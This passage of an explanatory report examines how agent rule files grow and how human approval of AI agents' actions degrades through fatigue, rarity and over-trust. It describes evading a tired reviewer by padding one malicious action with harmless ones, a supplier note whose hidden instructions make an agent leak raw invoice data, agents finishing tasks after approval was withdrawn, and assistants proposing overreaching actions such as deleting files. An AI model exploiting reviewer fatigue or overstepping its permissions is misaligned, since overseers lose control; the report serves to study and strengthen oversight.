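where e^(−ba) is the chance that somebody can still recover the reason and s(a) is the chance that the instruction is superfluous. The first factor shrinks so quickly that many instructions survive every future revision. If developers add A instructions per revision and a share S of them is never deleted, the file has about A × S × t instructions after t revisions, and it keeps growing even if the work stays the same. Chakrabarti's estimates put the half-life of a reason at 3.1 revisions and S at 74.5%, leaving rewrites aside.

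A developer who doesn't know the reason for an instruction would have to test what happens without it. Removing instructions one at a time isn't enough, because two of them may prevent the same problem, which returns only when both are gone. A complete test of n instructions would need up to 2^n combinations.

Overlapping exceptions create the same difficulty in code. If the hotel is also a gold-tier customer, two exceptions cover its refunds, and deleting only one has no effect on them. But the shop can test this without an agent by running its recorded refunds through any shorter list of rules, which gives an exact answer for each refund.

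Corrections also lengthen rule files written in prose. Cai, Li and colleagues (2026) surveyed 99 developers for *Rule Taxonomy and Evolution in AI IDEs*, and 78% said they changed rules to correct an AI's mistakes. The study separately examined 511 recorded rule changes and found that developers usually made these corrections by adding a prohibition. Only 32 of the 511 changes were corrections, however, and 22 of those added a rule. Developers removed an obsolete or redundant rule to tidy the file in 9 of the 511 changes. Most of the recorded changes extended the rules to new work or supplied background, so developers may remember corrections out of proportion to how often they make them.

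Longer instruction files may do less harm than one would expect. *Instruction Adherence in Coding Agent Configuration Files* (McMillan, 2026) reports on 1,650 Claude Code sessions, most of which included an instruction to begin every function the agent wrote with a certain comment. Files of 25, 100, 250 and 500 lines made no detectable difference to compliance, and neither did a contradictory instruction in a second file. For both, a statistical comparison favored "no effect" by at least 10 to 1. However, the instruction was trivial to follow and most of the added lines were ordinary project guidance, so the result may not hold for a file with 500 demanding rules.

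Software applies 500 coded rules as reliably as 25, but people have more trouble working out what the longer list allows as a whole.

### Six weeks in one repository

*Lessons Outlive Their Failures* (Hassanzadeh Aliabadi, 2026) tracked how one set of rules grew. The rules were for three AI agent tools that edited the researcher's own collection of job applications, language notes and deadlines every day. When an agent made a mistake that could happen again, the researcher's policy was to add a prose rule or a code check and log the reason. Nothing removed old rules automatically.

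The study recorded 118 failures, nearly all within six weeks in September and October 2026. Hassanzadeh Aliabadi fixed 57 by correcting the affected document, 38 with code and 23 with a prose rule. The same kind of failure recurred after 39 of the fixes and did not recur after 8. For the other 71 the outcome is unknown, in most cases because less than a week of the study remained. These counts make the fixes look less effective than they were, because a repeat counted immediately, but a fix counted as successful only after seven days without one.

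Outdated documentation was the largest group of failures, with 48, although 35 came from a single day of audits. Each new check stopped one form of outdated documentation, but a different form appeared within nine days.

The amount of rule text followed the pattern in Chakrabarti's data. The main rule file grew from 916 to 3,543 words in two weeks, so Hassanzadeh Aliabadi put a limit on its size. The file shrank, but rules moved into other files, and the total reached 17,366 words four days later. A manual clean-up cut the total by 32%, to 11,877 words. By the end of the six weeks it had risen to 15,122.

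One of the code checks blocked a harmless edit that only quoted a forbidden command. It also missed a dangerous git command when an extra option came before the part it searched for.

Hassanzadeh Aliabadi then tested whether a language model could find 47 known outdated statements. A single audit by Claude Sonnet 5.5 found 49.6% of them on average, and three audits together found 30 of the 47. The other two models did worse. Together, nine audits by the three models found 30 of the 37 statements that contradicted another current file, but only 2 of the 5 that conflicted only with the project's history. Many obsolete exceptions would be hard to find for the same reason. No current file at the shop contradicts the hotel's exception, and the sale that made it obsolete is not in the shop's records.

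The last experiment replayed five old failures on Sonnet 5.5, three times without the fix and three times with it.

| Old failure | Fix | Failures without the fix | Failures with the fix |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Leaving outdated counts in the documentation | Code check | 3 of 3 | 0 of 2 |
| Quoting a decision that a later one had reversed | Prose rule | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
| Using a forbidden dash in a cover letter | Code check | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
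| Destroying unsaved notes with a git command | Code check | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
| Greatly overestimating how long a task will take | Prose rule | Agent declined | Agent declined |

The agent declined one of the runs on outdated counts and all six on time estimates because another rule required it to put urgent deadlines first. In three of the remaining four scenarios, the old failure never occurred, with or without the fix, but this is limited evidence for deleting rules. A prose ban on the dash stayed in place throughout, and the agent never attempted the destructive git command, so neither result shows that the rule is unnecessary. Only the reversed-decision scenario removed a prose rule and then put the agent in the situation the rule was for.

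Two older models, Sonnet 4.5 and Sonnet 5, still used the forbidden dash in 2 of 12 letters. The check caught one of these letters, and the other was not checked. The prose rule on time estimates made no difference to Sonnet 4.5, which gave badly inflated estimates in 2 of 3 runs with or without it.

All of this comes from one person's repository, with three runs per condition, and the person who wrote most of the rules also ran the study. If a model still makes a mistake 20% of the time, the mistake won't appear in any of three runs about half the time (0.8^3 = 0.51). You would need 14 runs for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once.

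### Expiry, owners, scope and re-testing

The simplest way to remove the hotel's exception would have been to give it an end date. If the shop has N exceptions and each expires after T days, somebody has to consider 365 × N / T renewals a year. An exception that becomes obsolete at a random moment stays in force for another T/2 days on average. With 40 exceptions and a 90-day term, there would be about 162 renewals a year, and each obsolete exception would last an average of 45 days longer than needed. A 30-day term would reduce the 45 days to 15 but require about 487 renewals. When an exception expires, the refunds it covered go back to the supervisor until someone renews it. End dates also won't remove obsolete exceptions if whoever reviews the renewals approves them all without looking.

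*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) describes this trade-off. Asking people to renew permissions too rarely leaves stale ones in use, but asking too often tires them and leads them to give broad "remember my approval" permissions, the kind of exception that expiry should prevent. An end date can come at the wrong time, either halfway through the task or after it is complete. The paper also suggests limiting how many times a permission can be used and withdrawing it when a certain event occurs. For the shop, an exception for a recalled kettle could end when the manufacturer closes the recall.

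Santos-Grueiro's design goes further and checks the permission again when the agent acts. The service can issue a single-use permission for one exact effect and use it up in the same step as the action. Relying on the agent to notice a change is risky. In a test with five models, telling them promptly that an approval had changed prevented nearly all unauthorized effects with three of them and fewer with the other two. When they weren't told, all five usually finished the task anyway, even when they could have looked up the change. Single-use permissions can't replace a standing exception, though, because a standing exception is meant to remove the need to approve each action.

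*Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) proposes standing permissions for routine, reversible, low-stakes tasks and risk-dependent permissions for high-stakes ones. The shop might let an exception for $15 shipping refunds run indefinitely but have any exception above $500 expire quickly.

A named owner gives the shop someone to ask. There is indirect evidence for this in Chakrabarti's data, where people deleted their own instructions 1.33 times as often as other people's. Writing down the reason for an instruction may matter more, since owners leave and forget. Chakrabarti had AI systems maintain prompts over 51 rounds, with or without comments recording why they had added each instruction. Prompts with comments ended up 1.4% larger than a reference version, compared with 211% larger for prompts without them, and both kinds met 44% of the hidden requirements. These prompts were tiny, however,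 as the reference version for a similar set of tasks had only about two instructions. In real repositories, only 0.9% of instructions recorded a reason.

Narrow scope has the best support in the suppression data, because a narrow exception lets less through if nobody removes it. If the shop had limited the hotel's exception to kettles and $300, the new owners could do less with it. But narrow exceptions cover fewer future cases, so the shop will need more of them, and a longer list is harder to understand.

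Rules written because a model used to make a certain mistake are worth re-testing after a model change. Hassanzadeh Aliabadi's 30 runs took 10 minutes and cost about $3.55. Removing a rule too early can bring the failure back, as happened with the outdated counts in all three runs. Even a long series of clean runs is a poor reason to remove a check against destroying data, because the check is a small burden and one failure could do great damage.

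Switching the agent to a new model doesn't affect whether the hotel deserves special treatment, but it may matter for an exception that relies on the agent's judgment, such as one that waives approval when the agent has examined a photograph of the damage. Before deleting either kind of exception, the shop can replay last month's refunds without it and count how many would go to a supervisor, who would still need time to review them.

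## How many requests can a human reviewer handle before reviews get worse?

If the shop's supervisor spends 2 minutes on each refund request, an 8-hour day has room for 240. Reviews may get worse well before that limit. Approval fatigue is the decline in a reviewer's scrutiny as approval prompts accumulate, and people use the term for several different problems:

- **Too little time.** Requests arrive faster than the reviewer can read them.
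- **Habituation.** The reviewer pays less attention to a prompt that looks like all the earlier ones.
- **Rarity.** Bad requests are so uncommon that the reviewer stops expecting them.
- **Over-trust.** The reviewer assumes that the agent or the software has already got it right.

These problems need different remedies. A second supervisor would halve the number of requests each one reads, but improper refunds would be just as rare among them. Redesigning the prompt might hold a supervisor's attention without giving them more time for reviews.

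### Time and the queue

With a $50 limit, the shop's rule sends the supervisor 400 requests a day. If each review takes 2 minutes, 160 requests are left at the end of each day, and after five days the backlog is 800, more than three days' work. To finish all 400 on the same day, the supervisor could spend only 72 seconds on each.

Customers also have to wait when fewer than 240 requests arrive, because requests come in bunches and some take longer to review than others. The simplest model of this is the M/M/1 queue. It has one reviewer, and requests arrive at random moments, independently of each other. Review times also vary at random, so most are short and a few are long. If m is the average review time and ρ is the number of requests divided by the number the reviewer could handle, then

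```
average wait before review = m × ρ / (1 − ρ)
```

| Requests a day | ρ | Average wait | Supervisor's idle time |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 120 | 50% | 2 minutes | 4 hours |
| 200 | 83% | 10 minutes | 80 minutes |
| 230 | 96% | 46 minutes | 20 minutes |
| 240 | 100% | Grows without limit | None |

These are long-run averages, and they assume that unfinished requests carry over to the next morning. Customers would wait less if the supervisor started each day with an empty queue. They would wait longer during a product recall, when many of them would write in at once.

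The formula also shows why a busy supervisor might hurry. At 230 requests a day, cutting the average review from 120 seconds to 100 would shorten the average wait from 46 minutes to about 7. Customers notice long waits, but the shorter reviews go undetected unless an improper refund goes out.

### A model of a tiring reviewer

In the queue model, the supervisor reads the 200th request as carefully as the first. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, drops that assumption. The reviewer's reliability r is the chance of catching a dangerous action, and it depends on ℓ, the number of requests the reviewer has handled so far:

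```
r(ℓ) = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, ℓ − C))
```

The reviewer catches every dangerous action in the first C requests, where C is the reviewer's capacity. After that, the share caught falls by 2 percentage points with each request until it reaches 20%. With a capacity of 25, the reviewer catches half of the dangerous actions at the 50th request and a fifth from the 65th onwards.

Turan applied the formula to 125 actions by a coding agent. A guard scores each action for risk, using fixed rules for clear cases and a language model for the rest. It sends the riskier actions to the reviewer. A dangerous action can get through because the guard lets it run or because the tired reviewer approves it. When the guard sends more actions to the reviewer, it lets fewer dangerous ones run unreviewed, but the reviewer mistakenly approves more of them.

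| Reviewer's capacity | Safest share of actions to send | Dangerous actions let through at that share | Dangerous actions let through if the guard sends everything |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

Turan's study is a simulation with no human reviewers. Turan chose the fatigue curve instead of measuring it, and acknowledges that the main result follows directly from that choice. Turan also decided alone which of the 125 actions were dangerous. To estimate how much reviewers would disagree, Turan had a language model play three annotators with different attitudes to risk. The cautious one called 45 actions safe, and the pragmatic one called 87 safe.

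The percentages depend on how many of the actions are dangerous and where they fall in the list. Turan counts 83 of the 125 actions as dangerous, while only 9 of the shop's 400 requests are improper. If the dangerous actions were spread evenly through the list, the formula would give about 52% for a reviewer with a capacity of 25 who sees everything. The reported figure is 57%, which suggests that they came late in the list, when the simulated reviewer was already tired. The formula also has no term for breaks or sleep, so the simulated reviewer never recovers.

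The same model suggests that an attacker could exploit fatigue by hiding one malicious action behind many harmless ones. If the guard sends 88% of harmless actions to a reviewer with a capacity of 25, an attacker who adds 50 harmless actions succeeds 40% of the time. If it sends only 26%, the attack starts to work only after the attacker adds about 100. In either case, enough harmless actions will fatigue the simulated reviewer.

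### Warnings that people stop reading

The best evidence on habituation to prompts similar to approval requests comes from permission warnings on phones. In *Tuning Out Security Warnings*, Vance, Jenkins and colleagues (2018) asked students to download, try and rank three apps every weekday for three weeks. Before each installation, the app store listed the permissions the app requested. The researchers told the students to reject any app that requested any of four permissions, such as deleting their photos or charging purchases to their credit card, and required them to pass a quiz on these rules before they started.

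The analysis covers 102 students and 7,248 warnings, of which 2,695 listed a forbidden permission. Students rejected 87% of the risky apps at the start and 64% after three weeks. The rate fell to 55% for students whose warnings always looked the same, but only to 76% for those whose warnings kept changing in appearance, for example in color or animation.

The students saw fewer than five warnings a day, so they can't have run out of time. Rarity is also a poor explanation, because more than a third of the warnings were risky. The students may have learned that nothing bad happened when they installed a forbidden app, which would be reasonable and not a lapse of attention. But this was equally true for both groups, and the researchers assigned students at random, so the 21-point gap is good evidence that a warning's appearance matters.

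In a separate experiment, Vance and colleagues scanned participants' brains and tracked their eyes over a five-day week. Attention to repeated warnings fell during each session and recovered only partly overnight. In *How Polymorphic Warnings Reduce Habituation in the Brain*, Anderson, Kirwan and colleagues found that visual processing fell sharply after only the second exposure to a warning.

Notifications from other software can add to the problem. *The Fog of Warnings* reports two field experiments and a brain-scanning study in which people who had got used to ordinary notifications also responded less to security warnings. It attributes this to an unconscious process that can occur even when people know the difference between the two. A supervisor who dismisses chat messages and calendar reminders all day may therefore be partly habituated before the first refund request arrives.

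### Medical alerts

Prescribing software warns doctors about allergies and harmful drug interactions, and reminds them about overdue tests and vaccines. In *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue*, Ancker, Edwards and colleagues (2017) analyzed three and a half years of records from 112 primary care clinicians in and around New York. A typical clinician received more than 4,000 reminders and about 1,000 drug alerts a year, and accepted about 19% of the reminders. Clinicians accepted fewer than 1% of the drug alerts.

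Each additional reminder per visit was associated with a 30% lower acceptance rate. This is a relative decline, so a rate of 20% would become 14% with one more reminder and about 10% with two. Acceptance was also 10% lower when the share of reminders that repeated an earlier one for the same patient rose by 5 percentage points. The number of patients or visits a clinician had in a year made no detectable difference.

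Ancker and colleagues compared clinicians with each other, so they did not show that a clinician pays less attention to the tenth alert of the day than to the first. Clinicians who received more reminders may also have had more complicated patients, although the researchers adjusted for the patients' other illnesses.

Ancker and colleagues tested separately whether a new reminder loses its effect with time. Only one of six new reminders, for flu vaccination, showed an early peak followed by a fall, and patients who came in late in the season had probably been vaccinated elsewhere. The lack of a decline in the other five seems to contradict the experiment with phone warnings, but the clinicians had already seen thousands of similar reminders, so much of the habituation could have happened before the new ones appeared. Ancker and colleagues accept that this exposure may have hidden an effect.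 They also cite an earlier trial of alerts for recruiting patients into research, in which the response rate fell from about 50% to 35% over 36 weeks.

Findings from more recent studies are also mixed. A 2026 review, *Integrating clinical decision support systems, nursing vigilance, and physician prescribing patterns*, describes a study in British hospitals in which nurses who received more than 20 alerts a shift overrode more of them than nurses who received fewer than 10. That study relied partly on the nurses' self-reports and did not follow them over time.

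Doctors do keep responding to some alerts. *Analyzing the impact of pharmacogenomics-guided nonsteroidal anti-inflammatory drug alerts in clinical practice* covers warnings that appear when a patient's genes affect how the body breaks down certain common painkillers. Doctors accepted 1,479 of 2,361 alerts (63%), and the yearly rate stayed between 60% and 66% from 2020 to 2024. They accepted 40% of the alerts for patients who had taken such a painkiller before and, by subtraction, 96% of the others, so they were probably taking the patient's history into account. There were only about 470 of these alerts a year, which may partly explain why doctors kept accepting them.

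### When most alarms are false

A high override rate may also mean that the alerts are bad. *A Systematic Approach to Screen, Identify, and Correct Malfunctioning Interruptive Alerts* describes a hospital alert that tells doctors to verify a patient's home medications. It appears if the doctor opens the task before the pharmacist has finished the first part. The doctor can do nothing useful at that point, so overriding the alert is always correct.

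A doctor who overrides a useful alert may still follow its advice. Alanazi, Alalawi and Aldosari (2023), in *An Evaluation of Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts Produced by Clinical Decision Support Systems*, found that doctors at a Saudi hospital overrode 6,551 of 7,098 alerts (92.2%). The most common reason they gave, at 33%, was that they would monitor the patient as recommended, and another 27.1% said they would adjust the dose as recommended. So in about three-fifths of cases, the doctor said they would follow the advice of the alert they overrode. Some may have chosen these reasons only to get past the screen quickly, and the records don't show which doctors meant what they said.

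Security operations centres, the teams that watch an organization's computers for signs of attack, have a similar problem. For *99% False Positives* (2022), Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic surveyed 20 people who work in these centres and interviewed 21 from seven centres. The 99% in the title is one analyst's estimate. One survey respondent reported that about 1 in 100 investigated alerts was a real threat, while another reported 50 in 200. Fourteen of the 20 respondents agreed that their tools often produced false positives, and two disagreed.

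According to the interviews, most of these alarms are "benign triggers", meaning that the software correctly detected what its rule describes but the activity was legitimate. One customer, for example, sold a piece of furniture that the analyst assumed was a fold-down "drop table". "Drop table" is also a database command that attackers use to delete data, so every sale set off an alarm. The team couldn't switch the rule off because it also detected real attacks. Similarly, the shop's $200 limit works as written when it stops an honest refund for an expensive coffee machine, but the supervisor still has to find out whether anything is wrong.

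Constant false alarms can make people distrust a correct one. Alahmadi and colleagues describe the 2013 theft of credit card data from the retailer Target. A new detection tool found the attackers' malware, and Target's security centre in Bangalore passed the alarm to colleagues in Minneapolis, who took no action. The tool could have deleted the malware automatically, but Target's staff had switched that function off. The researchers suggest that the team was skeptical of the alarm, but a single case can't show how often earlier false alarms lead people to ignore a real one.

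### People miss what they rarely see

Improper refunds would be rare even if the supervisor had plenty of time and every prompt looked different. Psychologists study the effect of rarity with visual search tasks, in which people look for a target, such as a letter T among Ls or a weapon in an X-ray of a bag, and report whether it is there. Wolfe and colleagues ran the first such experiment on rarity. According to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*, people in that experiment missed 7% of the targets when 50% of the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did.

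Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications to find out what changes when targets become rare. They separated two quantities that psychologists calculate from H, the share of targets that a person finds, and F, the share of images without a target in which the person reports one:

```
sensitivity:  d′ = z(H) − z(F)
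criterion:    c  = −½ × (z(H) + z(F))
```

Here z converts a percentage into a position on the bell curve. Sensitivity is how well the person can tell the two kinds of image apart, and the criterion is how much evidence the person needs before reporting a target. When targets were rare, the criterion rose by about 1.8 standard deviations on average, and sensitivity did not change reliably. People could still tell the images apart but were more reluctant to report a target.

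In the shop, this reluctance could look like an improvement. Suppose the supervisor's sensitivity is 2 and the criterion is 0. The supervisor then catches 84% of improper refunds and wrongly refuses 16% of proper ones. Now suppose the criterion rises to 0.8 while sensitivity stays the same.

| Among 400 requests, 9 of them improper | Criterion 0 | Criterion 0.8 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Proper refunds refused | 62 | 14 |
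| Improper refunds approved | 1.4 | 3.8 |
| All mistakes | 63 | 18 |

The supervisor makes far fewer mistakes overall and fewer honest customers complain, but more than twice as many improper refunds go out. If both kinds of mistake do equal harm, the supervisor is right to change. But when an agent can delete a database, one harmful action that the reviewer misses could do more damage than all the false refusals combined.

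Caruso and colleagues found a larger shift when people learned after each image whether they had been right. With rare targets, nearly all of this feedback confirms that there was nothing to find. Many real reviewers get little such feedback, so the laboratory results may overstate the effect on them. The researchers also found signs of publication bias, and fewer than half of the roughly 140 comparisons that met their criteria reported enough data to use. They found no reliable difference between professionals and novices.

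Another explanation is that people's minds wander when they rarely find anything. Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026), in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, analyzed data from 60 people who each searched about 1,400 displays for a letter T. The T appeared in 10% of the displays for some people and 50% for others. After one in four displays, the researchers asked whether the person had been thinking about the task or something else. People missed more targets when their minds had wandered. In most of the statistical comparisons, the rarity of the target explained little more about the misses once the model included mind wandering.

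This doesn't fit neatly with the criterion results. People whose minds wandered also reported more targets that weren't there, while a higher criterion should make such reports less common. If mind wandering were the whole explanation, sensitivity should also fall when targets are rare, but Caruso and colleagues found no reliable fall. Dewis and colleagues conclude that rarity probably has some direct effect too. They observed mind wandering but didn't control it, so their experiment can't prove that it caused the misses.

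The effect also occurs outside the laboratory, among trained radiologists, airport screeners and drivers looking for hazards, according to *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (2026). *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* cites miss rates as high as 30% for radiologists and 95% for baggage screeners. Those figures don't measure the effect of rarity alone, because a real tumor or a hidden weapon can also be harder to see than a letter on a screen.

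### Trusting the agent too much

Over-trust could affect even the first request of the day. Suppose the agent writes that a photograph shows a cracked water tank, and the supervisor approves the refund without opening the photograph. Even a rested supervisor with plenty of time might do this, believing that the agent has checked. That belief is reasonable if the agent has been right 500 times, but a supervisor who relies on it will miss the one photograph that shows a different machine.

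The studies of alerts and visual search provide little evidence of how often this happens. Ancker and colleagues did find that nurse practitioners accepted 0.9% of drug alerts and physicians 0.2%. After adjustment for other factors, the nurse practitioners were more than four times as likely to accept an alert. The researchers suggest that one reason may be that nurse practitioners have less training in pharmacology. If so, people defer more to software on subjects they know less about. But both groups rejected nearly every alert, and nobody checked whether the extra acceptances were mistakes.

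### From alerts to approval prompts

A prescription goes ahead if the doctor ignores an alert, whereas an agent that needs approval waits until its supervisor responds, so a dangerous action goes through only if the supervisor approves it. This makes approval prompts safer than alerts when the supervisor is away. They may be no safer when the supervisor is trying to clear a queue, because approving a prompt is then the easiest way to get rid of it.

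It also matters whose work the prompt interrupts. In *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals* (2026), clinicians described quickly dismissing alerts that appeared when they opened a patient's chart for another reason. A programmer whose coding agent stops to ask about a command is in much the same position, as were the students who wanted to install an app and finish their assignment. But for the shop's supervisor, as for a security analyst, reviewing is the job, and the customer is the one who waits. The results on phone warnings therefore probably apply better to the programmer than to the supervisor.

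The laboratory tasks are also much simpler. A person can find a T among Ls in seconds, with all the evidence on the screen. The supervisor may have to open the order, look at a photograph and read earlier messages before judging a refund. These extra steps give the supervisor more ways to notice a problem, but the supervisor may skip some of them when the queue is long.

These differences make it unsafe to borrow a daily limit from another field. The students' decisions got worse at fewer than five warnings a day, while the number of patients clinicians saw in a year had no detectable effect on how they responded to alerts. Turan's capacity of 25 is an assumption. The shop's figure of 240 is only the number of 2-minute reviews that fit into a day, and it does not predict the quality of the last review.

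The shop can't tell from the approval rate how many requests its supervisor can handle before reviews get worse. Of the 400 requests that the $50 limit produces, 391 are proper, so a perfect supervisor would approve 97.75% of them. A supervisor who approved everything without reading it would have a rate of 100%, and one who refused nine requests at random would have the same rate as the perfect supervisor.

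## What happens when people approve agents' actions one by one?

Anthropic reported in August 2026 that Claude Code users accept 97% of approval prompts. In March, it had reported 93%. The company takes the high rate as a sign that many users approve actions without reading the prompts.

As with the shop's supervisor, the approval rate alone doesn't show whether reviewers are careful. If 1% of actions are bad, a perfect reviewer would approve 99%, more than Claude Code's users do. A reviewer who catches every bad action but rejects 2% of the good ones would approve about 97%, the same as one who catches no bad actions and rejects 3% of the good ones. The rise from 93% to 97% is just as hard to interpret, because people may be reading less or newer models may be proposing fewer actions people object to.

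Anthropic also reports that users reject 39% of the plans Claude Code presents, but only 3% of individual actions. Users evidently read some of what the agent proposes. However, a difference in attention does not fully explain the gap, because people often reject a plan when they would prefer another approach, and a single command rarely involves that choice.

Approval rates also miss some human oversight, because stopping an agent halfway through a task doesn't count as rejecting a prompt. Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic's Claude Code* describes a study of millions of interactions, in which experienced users more often let the agent work without step-by-step approval but also interrupted it more often.

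To count the bad actions that people approve, researchers need actions they already know are bad. They can plant some among ordinary requests or start from damage that agents have already done.

### One dangerous command per session

Anthropic used planted commands in the largest trial so far. It hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor, and they knew only that they were taking part in a coding study. Partway through each session, the software replaced the text of one approval prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Nothing dangerous ran even if the tester approved it. Anthropic then gave the same commands to Claude Code's model-based reviewer.

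The testers rejected 143 of the commands (13.6%), and the model-based reviewer blocked 937 (89%). Anthropic also reports how many commands only one of them caught, and the other two figures in this table follow by subtraction:

| | Tester rejected | Tester approved |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Model-based reviewer blocked | 137 | 800 |
| Model-based reviewer allowed | 6 | 110 |

The testers caught only 6 of the 116 commands that the model-based reviewer missed. If either the testers or the model could have stopped a command, together they would have caught 89.6%, barely more than the model alone.

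Testers rejected about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so this comparison is between different people. If hasty testers got through more prompts, part of the decline would be due to their haste rather than fatigue.

With more than a thousand testers, chance alone would move the 13.6% by only about 2 percentage points either way. The design raises larger doubts. Anthropic sells Claude Code and, as with its figures on allow-rules, had a reason to publish striking results. Its announcement doesn't list the commands, so outsiders can't judge how obvious the danger was. It also doesn't report how often testers rejected harmless prompts.

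The testers worked in an environment built for the study, where a destructive command could not harm anything they cared about. That probably made them more willing to approve. In a survey reported in *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026), 82.2% of software practitioners said they were more likely to grant permission in a controlled or isolated environment. But the testers also knew somebody was evaluating them, which may have made them more careful, although they may have thought the evaluation was about their coding.

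The trial is therefore better evidence about routine clicking than about deliberate review. Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves. In March, it wrote that switching to the model-based reviewer was arguably a step backwards for anyone who checks every action carefully.

### Seven unrequested actions in one day

People did much better in an experiment reported in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026). The 113 participants, none of whom had a professional software background, each supervised an assistant through a simulated day of email, a trip to the airport and tidying up afterwards. The assistant proposed 18 actions, of which 11 were necessary for the day's tasks and 7 were overreach.

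One group of 34 people had to approve or deny every action. They approved 96 of 238 instances of overreach (40.3%) and denied about 6% of the necessary actions. Another group of 35 first wrote standing rules and then decided only the cases that their rules sent back to them. The table shows how often each group approved the overreach it was asked about.

| Overreach | People asked about every action | People asked because of their own rule |
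| --- | --- | --- |
| Call the airport to confirm the flight | 88.2% | 100.0% |
| Add $12 travel insurance | 35.3% | 61.3% |
| Permanently delete an old work timesheet | 35.3% | 58.6% |
| Read recent bank transactions | 35.3% | 65.2% |
| Read private messages | 35.3% | 73.9% |
| Buy a $25 airport lounge pass | 32.4% | 61.3% |
| Post publicly that the user is traveling | 20.6% | 48.4% |

Some of these approvals may not be mistakes. Nobody had asked the assistant to call the airport, but many travelers would welcome the call. Excluding that call, the first group approved 32.4% of the overreaching actions. About a third of the group also approved permanently deleting a file, which is harder to defend.

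A third group of 44 people received fewer prompts because a language model had already let 8 of the 18 actions through. The remaining 10 included all 7 instances of overreach, and the group approved 46.1% of them, so receiving fewer and riskier requests did not make people stricter. But even 18 requests may be too few to tire anyone, in which case reducing the number would relieve little fatigue.

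### Why did Yan's participants catch more?

Yan's first group caught about 60% of the overreach, while Anthropic's testers caught 13.6% of the dangerous commands. No experiment has tested the differences between the two studies one at a time, so any explanation of the gap is an inference.

Session length can explain only a little of the gap. Yan's participants finished in about 11 minutes, but even early in their sessions, Anthropic's testers rejected only about 17% of the dangerous commands.

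The frequency of bad actions is a more likely explanation for the gap. In Yan's study, 7 of 18 requests were overreach, so participants soon had reason to expect more. Anthropic's testers saw one dangerous command among possibly dozens of ordinary ones. Visual search experiments found that people are reluctant to report rare targets, and this effect could be large enough to produce the whole gap. If Anthropic's testers could tell good actions from bad as well as Yan's participants could, but reluctance led them to reject only 13.6% of the bad ones, they would have rejected only about 0.2% of the harmless ones. The rate at which they actually rejected harmless actions would help test this explanation.

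The tasks also differed. Yan's participants only had to supervise, and each prompt described the action in plain language, including the amount or the recipient. Anthropic's testers were trying to write code, and the prompt interrupted them with a command they had to interpret. The shop's supervisor has review as the main task, as Yan's participants did, but sees bad requests at a low rate closer to that in Anthropic's test.

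### Choosing "ask" postpones the decision

Yan expected standing rules to help because people would set them calmly in advance. The 35 people who set standing rules chose allow, ask or never for each of four categories: spending money, sending or publishing something, deleting something, and reading private information. But they blocked 20.1 percentage points less overreach than the people who decided on every action separately.

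They set 114 of their 140 rules to "ask", 16 to "never" and 10 to "allow". Most of the overreach therefore triggered an approval prompt, and they approved 133 of these 199 prompts (66.8%).

The 66.8% leaves out people who had already chosen "never", which makes the rest look more permissive. But this can't explain the whole difference. Counting all 245 instances of overreach, including those that a rule blocked or allowed automatically, 60.4% went through, compared with 40.3% for the group without rules. Yan added people to the rule-writing group late in the study to even out the group sizes. Among the people randomly assigned before then, the gap was larger, at 25.0 points, although only 16 of them had written rules.

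The study doesn't show why people approved more after writing rules. They may have felt that the rules already protected them, or taken a prompt as a sign that the system was working and the action was acceptable. Before the simulated day began, participants had also said how the assistant should handle examples of the same actions. In 56 cases, an "ask" rule later prompted someone to decide on an action for which they had answered "never", and they approved it in 24 of those cases.

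For private information, "never" would have blocked all the overreach and none of the necessary actions. Only 10 of the 35 people chose it, and 23 chose "ask". Those 23 couldn't have known in advance that every request for private information would be overreach, so "ask" was a reasonable choice. But "ask" seems cautious only if the person who chose it will read the prompt carefully later.

The rules reduced the average number of prompts from 18.0 to 10.9, but they did not clearly save time, because writing them also took time. People who decided every action spent an average of 142 seconds on all 18, or about 8 seconds per action.

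### What the prompt leaves out

Some approval prompts don't contain the information needed for a good decision. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao et al., 2026) gives the example of a user who asked Codex to replace one word in a file. The approval prompt showed a line of code that combined several commands, and the user had to work out whether it would do anything besides replace the word. A short command that runs a script, such as `python3 setup.py`, can be just as hard to understand.

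Other approval prompts are clear but leave out the earlier events that make an action wrong. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who asks an agent to send only summary totals to an auditor. Instructions hidden in a supplier's note lead the agent to copy raw invoice rows into report.csv. The agent then asks for permission to send that file to the auditor. The user has already approved the recipient and the file name looks ordinary, so a prompt that shows only this step gives the user no reason to refuse.

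Hossain and colleagues tested four approval screens on 80 unpaid volunteers, with 20 people per screen. Each person decided on 12 requests, half of them malicious, for a total of 960 decisions.

| What the screen shows | Malicious requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Median time per decision |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
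| The exact tool and values | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
| Also the user's original restriction and a log of every step | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
| The same facts, organized around the action's consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

For the invoice, the last screen shows that the agent built the attachment from raw invoice rows and that the action would send it to the auditor. The screen also shows the user's restriction but doesn't label the action a violation, so the reviewer has to compare the two.

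The volunteers got better at telling malicious requests from harmless ones, but they also became more willing to refuse. By the formulas in the previous section, their sensitivity rose from about 1.3 with the first screen to 1.8 with the last, while their criterion fell from about 0.75 to 0.2. They therefore stopped more malicious requests partly by refusing more requests overall, including harmless ones.

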